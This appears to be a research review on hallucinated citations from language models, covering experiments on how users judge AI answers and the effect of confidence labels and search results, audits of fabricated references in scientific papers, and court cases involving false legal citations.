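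Warren and colleagues' main experiment shows how hard it can be to judge an unfamiliar answer from its appearance. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong, some badly. One gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high, and another multiplied force by mass where it should have divided. On a 5-point accuracy scale, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

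Users' lack of knowledge is a better explanation for why checks fail than for why people check less often. It could contribute to a decline in checking if a session moves from a subject the user knows to details they don't. It also matters less for some citation errors than others, since almost anyone can search for a title, but judging whether a paper supports a technical claim may take years of training.

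Users may check less because earlier successes lead them to trust the model. This explanation has the most direct support, but that support comes largely from 11 cases and a few interviews.

### Confidence and source labels

Warren and colleagues tested factuality indicators, labels meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. Some participants saw "high confidence" or "low confidence", some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer.

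The labels had little effect. Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with high-confidence indicators and 3.62 with low-confidence ones. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15, so the labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though they were arbitrary. Trust differed slightly between some kinds of label. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the kind of label no longer had a significant one.

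The experiment cannot show whether an accurate confidence label would help people find errors. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so a participant who followed them would have done no better than chance. Participants also rated a screenshot instead of using a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure whether a low-confidence label prompts people to check.

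A confidence indicator could even discourage checking. In interviews that Warren and colleagues held beforehand, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Others took it as the chance that the answer was right, or as the share of the answer that was accurate. Users who see the same 85% label could therefore differ in whether they open a source.

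### Sources and inconsistencies

Sources have worked better than confidence labels. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when the model supplied sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its correct ones, though some over-reliance remained. Both effects matter, because a feature that only makes people suspicious also leads them to reject good answers.

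Inconsistencies within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In a long session, for example, a model might date a paper to 2019 in one reply and 2021 in another. A user who notices can tell that at least one date is wrong without looking up the paper. Matching dates are only weak evidence that the date is right, since the model may have copied the first one.

According to Warren and colleagues, the sources in Kim and colleagues' study also made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the model's answers more credible. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the model. For people who don't open the links, a citation may raise trust without giving any protection against errors. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a link makes it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research".

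Their experiment only weakly supports this effect. Participants could see the source icons but could not open them, so any extra trust must have come from sources they had not read. Trust was higher with the icons than with confidence percentages, but not significantly higher than with no indicator.

### Search results beside the answer

If people don't open links, a chatbot can put the evidence where they will see it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 560 American adults in *Catch Me if You Search*. Each participant rated nine answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Three answers were correct, three contained a small error and three contained a gross one. For the gum question, the small error was that swallowed gum can often block the intestines, and the gross error was that it can wrap itself around the internal organs and cause uncontrollable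 laughter.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a web search for each question and upload a screenshot of the results. The table shows the average accuracy ratings on a 5-point scale.

| Type of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
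| Gross error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, participants rated correct answers 0.32 points above those with a small error. The gap widened to 0.62 when they were given results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Both kinds of search lowered ratings of false answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches raised ratings of correct answers. The search results were about equally relevant and accurate in the two groups, so their quality does not explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust evidence an AI uses to confirm its own answer.

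People were better at judging the model's answers when they had search results, but they thought less of the model. On a 5-point scale covering qualities such as reliability and helpfulness, their rating fell from 3.55 without search results to 3.34 with supplied results and 3.33 when they searched for themselves. A company that measures success by user satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that helps people find errors.

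Even with search results, answers with a small error scored above the middle of the scale. Small errors are also the most similar to a corrupted reference or a slightly overstated claim. The benefit of searching probably also depends on good results, and about nine in ten searches returned at least one correct answer. Someone checking a claim about an obscure paper may find nothing useful, or find other pages that repeat the mistake.

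The experiment also made checking unusually likely, because one group had the results in front of them and the other could not continue without searching. It used only nine unrelated questions, so it did not test whether people would still read a panel of results beside their fortieth answer.

### Prompts that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users stop and think before they accept an answer. It might delay the answer, ask for their own judgment first or ask them to consider alternatives. In experiments cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI. They studied decisions made with AI advice, not references in a long conversation.

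Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *VArify* that a forced pause makes a system more annoying to use and prompts people to think without directing them to the error. They therefore built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. The evidence comes from a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software compiled from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

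The researchers first watched five graduate students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it, after deliberately introducing errors into the system. Some students focused on the chatbot's answer and used it to judge the evidence, or trusted the tables because they looked well organised. Some errors were also hard to see. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but not spinach, and the only sign was a missing row in a table.

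In a second study, six people with experience in food science used the new system. They inspected evidence before they saw the answer, and some traced discrepancies back to the system's choice of evidence. But Lee and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the answer first, so the study does not measure how much the pause improved accuracy or changed trust. The study also revealed that a pause cannot help users notice a fact that is missing from both the evidence on the screen and their own knowledge, because nothing prompts them to look for it.

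Constant pauses would also add to the effort that discourages checking. Dissanayake and colleagues propose saving prompts for when they matter most, such as after a failure, before important work changes hands, or when the existing tests cover little. For citations, software might ask the user to open the source when they copy a cited paragraph into a manuscript. Users would then be prompted to check claims just before using them outside the conversation, however late in the session.

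## False citations that reach papers, courts and reports

A false reference that nobody catches during a session can end up in a published paper, a court filing or a government report. The best evidence comes from scientific papers, because researchers can compare recent reference lists with those from before ChatGPT. Evidence from courts is mainly individual cases that judges noticed.

### An audit of 111 million references

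Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers first looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were probably not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They found some of the rest on Google Scholar.

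Some of the references that were still unmatched were real works that no index lists, and others had titles that the software had garbled. Such failures also occurred before people used language models. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and only the excess as hallucination. For example, if 600 of every 100,000 references had no match in 2021 and 990 had none in 2025, the excess would be 390, or 0.39% of references.

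| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated non-existent references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN had the highest rate, but PMC accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total. If the trends continued until December, the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

This reading depends on ordinary errors staying constant, and they might have increased if authors began citing more works that the indexes had not yet added. However, rates were also higher in fields whose abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of these signs, so language models are the most likely main cause.

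The timing is harder to explain, because researchers took up AI writing help in early 2023, more than a year before the steepest rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because AI search and research agents arrived later. But web search makes each reference less likely to be false, so this explanation works only if people also began taking many more references from models.

Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A few authors with wholly invented bibliographies therefore can't account for the increase. Zhao and colleagues think many authors accept a mix of real and false suggestions without checking them all.

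The estimate is probably too low. It leaves out real titles with false authors, and the method accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. A false reference that enough authors copy, like the one Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers, could therefore count as real. The method also works less well for niche journals and heavily mathematical papers, and it can't detect unsupported claims, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common.

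### Who cites false references and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing hallucinated references with other papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, the affected papers' last authors had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PMC. Hallucinated references were also more common among people writing alone or in small teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist.

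By 2025, these authors had largely caught up in output. Relative to the comparison group, their productivity had grown by a factor of 1.3 in PMC and 3.1 on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models help inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. But career stage could explain part of the growth, because someone who started publishing in 2022 would normally write more by 2025 even without AI.

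Names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than names in real ones to match an actual researcher. When they did match, the researcher had 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and was slightly more likely to have a male name. This is consistent with models producing familiar names most readily. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. Models may be shifting credit towards them through accurate citations too, or authors who don't know a field well may cite its most famous names even without a model's influence.

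### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the hallucination rate in these manuscripts was 2.2%, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so this figure mainly shows how many affected manuscripts they had no other reason to reject.

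To see whether journals removed false references, the researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Rates were highest in the tenth of journals with the least impact and lowest in the tenth with the most, but there was no clear pattern in between.

The 85.3% doesn't include manuscripts that journals rejected. In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that Grounded AI, which sells citation checks, flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in publications. Journals may therefore reject many affected manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

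### Why the published rates differ

The *Lancet* audit gives a rate per paper. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, report that the share of biomedical papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 two years later. Between January and mid-February 2026, it was one in 277. One in 277 is 0.36%, which looks close to Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for PMC, but their figure is a share of references. The two kinds of rate are related as follows:

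share of papers affected = n × r / m

Here n is the average number of references in a paper, r is the share of references that are false, and m is the average number of false references in an affected paper. If papers average 40 references, 0.1% of references are false, and each affected paper contains two false ones, then 2% of papers are affected.

Longer reference lists widen the gap between the share of references that are fabricated and the share of papers that contain one. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter found that only 0.14% of the references in 50 survey papers were fabricated, but 4 of the papers (8%) contained at least one. The papers had 186 references on average. If the 13 fabricated references had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 11 papers, but two papers contained 11 of the 13.

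In their biomedical audit, Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper and found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. That is about 0.014% of references, roughly a nineteenth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found for the same archive.

The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references with a PubMed identifier. A non-existent paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Most of the excluded references were to websites, books and other unindexed material, but any invented papers without an identifier would have been excluded too. The validation also did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess, on the other hand, may include some real works.

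Audits of computer science conferences have found higher rates per paper. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked for references that mentioned one of the conferences or arXiv but had no close title match, then checked these by hand. The share of papers with at least one hallucinated citation rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. These figures include some corrupted references, which resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong. The researchers stopped checking a paper after confirming one false citation, so they have no rate per reference.

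Shmatko and colleagues scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and published GPTZero's list of 100 hallucinated citations. Their article gives both 51 and 53 as the number of affected papers, about 1.1% either way. The list leaves out plausible human errors and cases that others had already reported, so it is not a full count. Russinovich and colleagues found a much higher rate for the same conference, with at least two likely hallucinated citations in about one in twenty papers.

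Naddaf and Quill examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025, across fields and from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. If the rate in the full sample held everywhere, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications would be affected, though the five publishers may not be typical of the rest. The true number in the sample is probably higher than 65, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky.

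| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | About 1.6% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three computational linguistics conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 surveys about language models | 8% |

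### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

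The recent fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database had about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Charlotin therefore seems to have added about 230 older decisions since December, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also can't show what share of filings contain false citations, since it includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

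Most American cases involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them and 587 for lawyers. Entries for lawyers had risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by then in 2026.

False citations have also affected courts' own decisions. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and sent the case back. Charlotin records two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

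Some lawyers have filed fabricated facts as well as false citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. To catch this kind of error, a lawyer has to compare the testimony with the trial record, because searching for the cited cases would not reveal it.

Penalties range from a warning to the loss of a case. Among American lawyers who had to pay, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, and later ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In November 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported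 that the court had banned the lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

Courts also consider how lawyers respond when their false citations are discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported.

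Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The court in *Fletcher* had considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

### Proving that AI was responsible

Judges often infer AI use from the false citation itself. In one New York case, the lawyer blamed viruses and malware. Vaquill found that the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries for lawyers. ChatGPT was the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named products sold specifically to lawyers. Too few entries name a tool to show which tools make the most errors. British figures are similarly uncertain because the 100 cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases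 & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) include suspected as well as confirmed ones.

Lawyers are responsible for errors in their filings whatever the cause, so a court can punish a false citation without identifying its origin. The origin matters more to researchers who want to measure how many errors AI causes.

A scientist can cite a non-existent paper without using AI, by copying a false entry from Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues found one such entry, for a supposed 2024 conference paper that other papers had already cited. A language model may have invented the paper.

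Some false references may also be deliberate. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core co-authors and together contained 15 fabricated references. A paper mill might use a language model to write such references, but the references alone don't prove that it did.

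In May 2025, the news site NOTUS reported that the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission had cited seven nonexistent studies in its first report, which was on children's health. The Washington Post then found that some of the report's web addresses contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. The marker suggests that someone used ChatGPT to prepare the references, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the studies. The White House blamed formatting problems, said these did not undermine the report's substance, and issued a corrected version.

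### Whether a false reference invalidates the work

According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. But after GPTZero published its list, the conference's organisers told Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

ICLR treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. Because detection tools raise false alarms, it acts only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. It can also reject submissions from reviewers whose reviews contain hallucinated references. GPTZero first found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026. Naddaf and Quill report that in a larger screening of more than 700,000 citations, it flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts for manual checking. The organisers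 rejected the manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many there were. arXiv has also introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

Publishers vary in how strictly they treat hallucinated references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions containing them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not let the authors resubmit.

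The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac compares a published paper with hallucinated citations to a plane flying with non-existent bolts. Cabanac wants publishers to issue a prompt warning about such a paper and then decide whether to correct or retract it. One paper in a dental journal contained a corrupted reference to Cabanac's own work. A co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference.

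Sakai and colleagues oppose penalizing papers that a conference has already accepted. They argue that reviewers accepted them for their contributions, and that authors may have copied the errors from a database. They would rather give authors tools to check references before submission and encourage them to correct mistakes afterwards.

A false reference can do more damage in a systematic review, where the cited studies are the evidence, than in the introduction to an experimental paper, where it does not change the measurements. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that inventing a reference in a systematic review can amount to fabricating data. Topaz and colleagues found that fabricated references were also more common in review articles, with at least one in 16.7 of every 10,000,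 compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers.

Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that hallucinated references more often reflect broader faults in a paper than an isolated mistake. The manuscripts that arXiv rejected support this, because they contained far more false references even though moderators had not systematically checked references when rejecting them. A single bad reference is weaker evidence of broader faults, and 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two.

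Courts also consider what depended on the false authority. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on non-existent authorities. In other cases that Charlotin lists, a Canadian tribunal ignored the argument that cited a fabricated case, and an appeals court in Maryland struck out part of a brief.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team had flagged in the *Lancet* audit were still in the literature without a correction.
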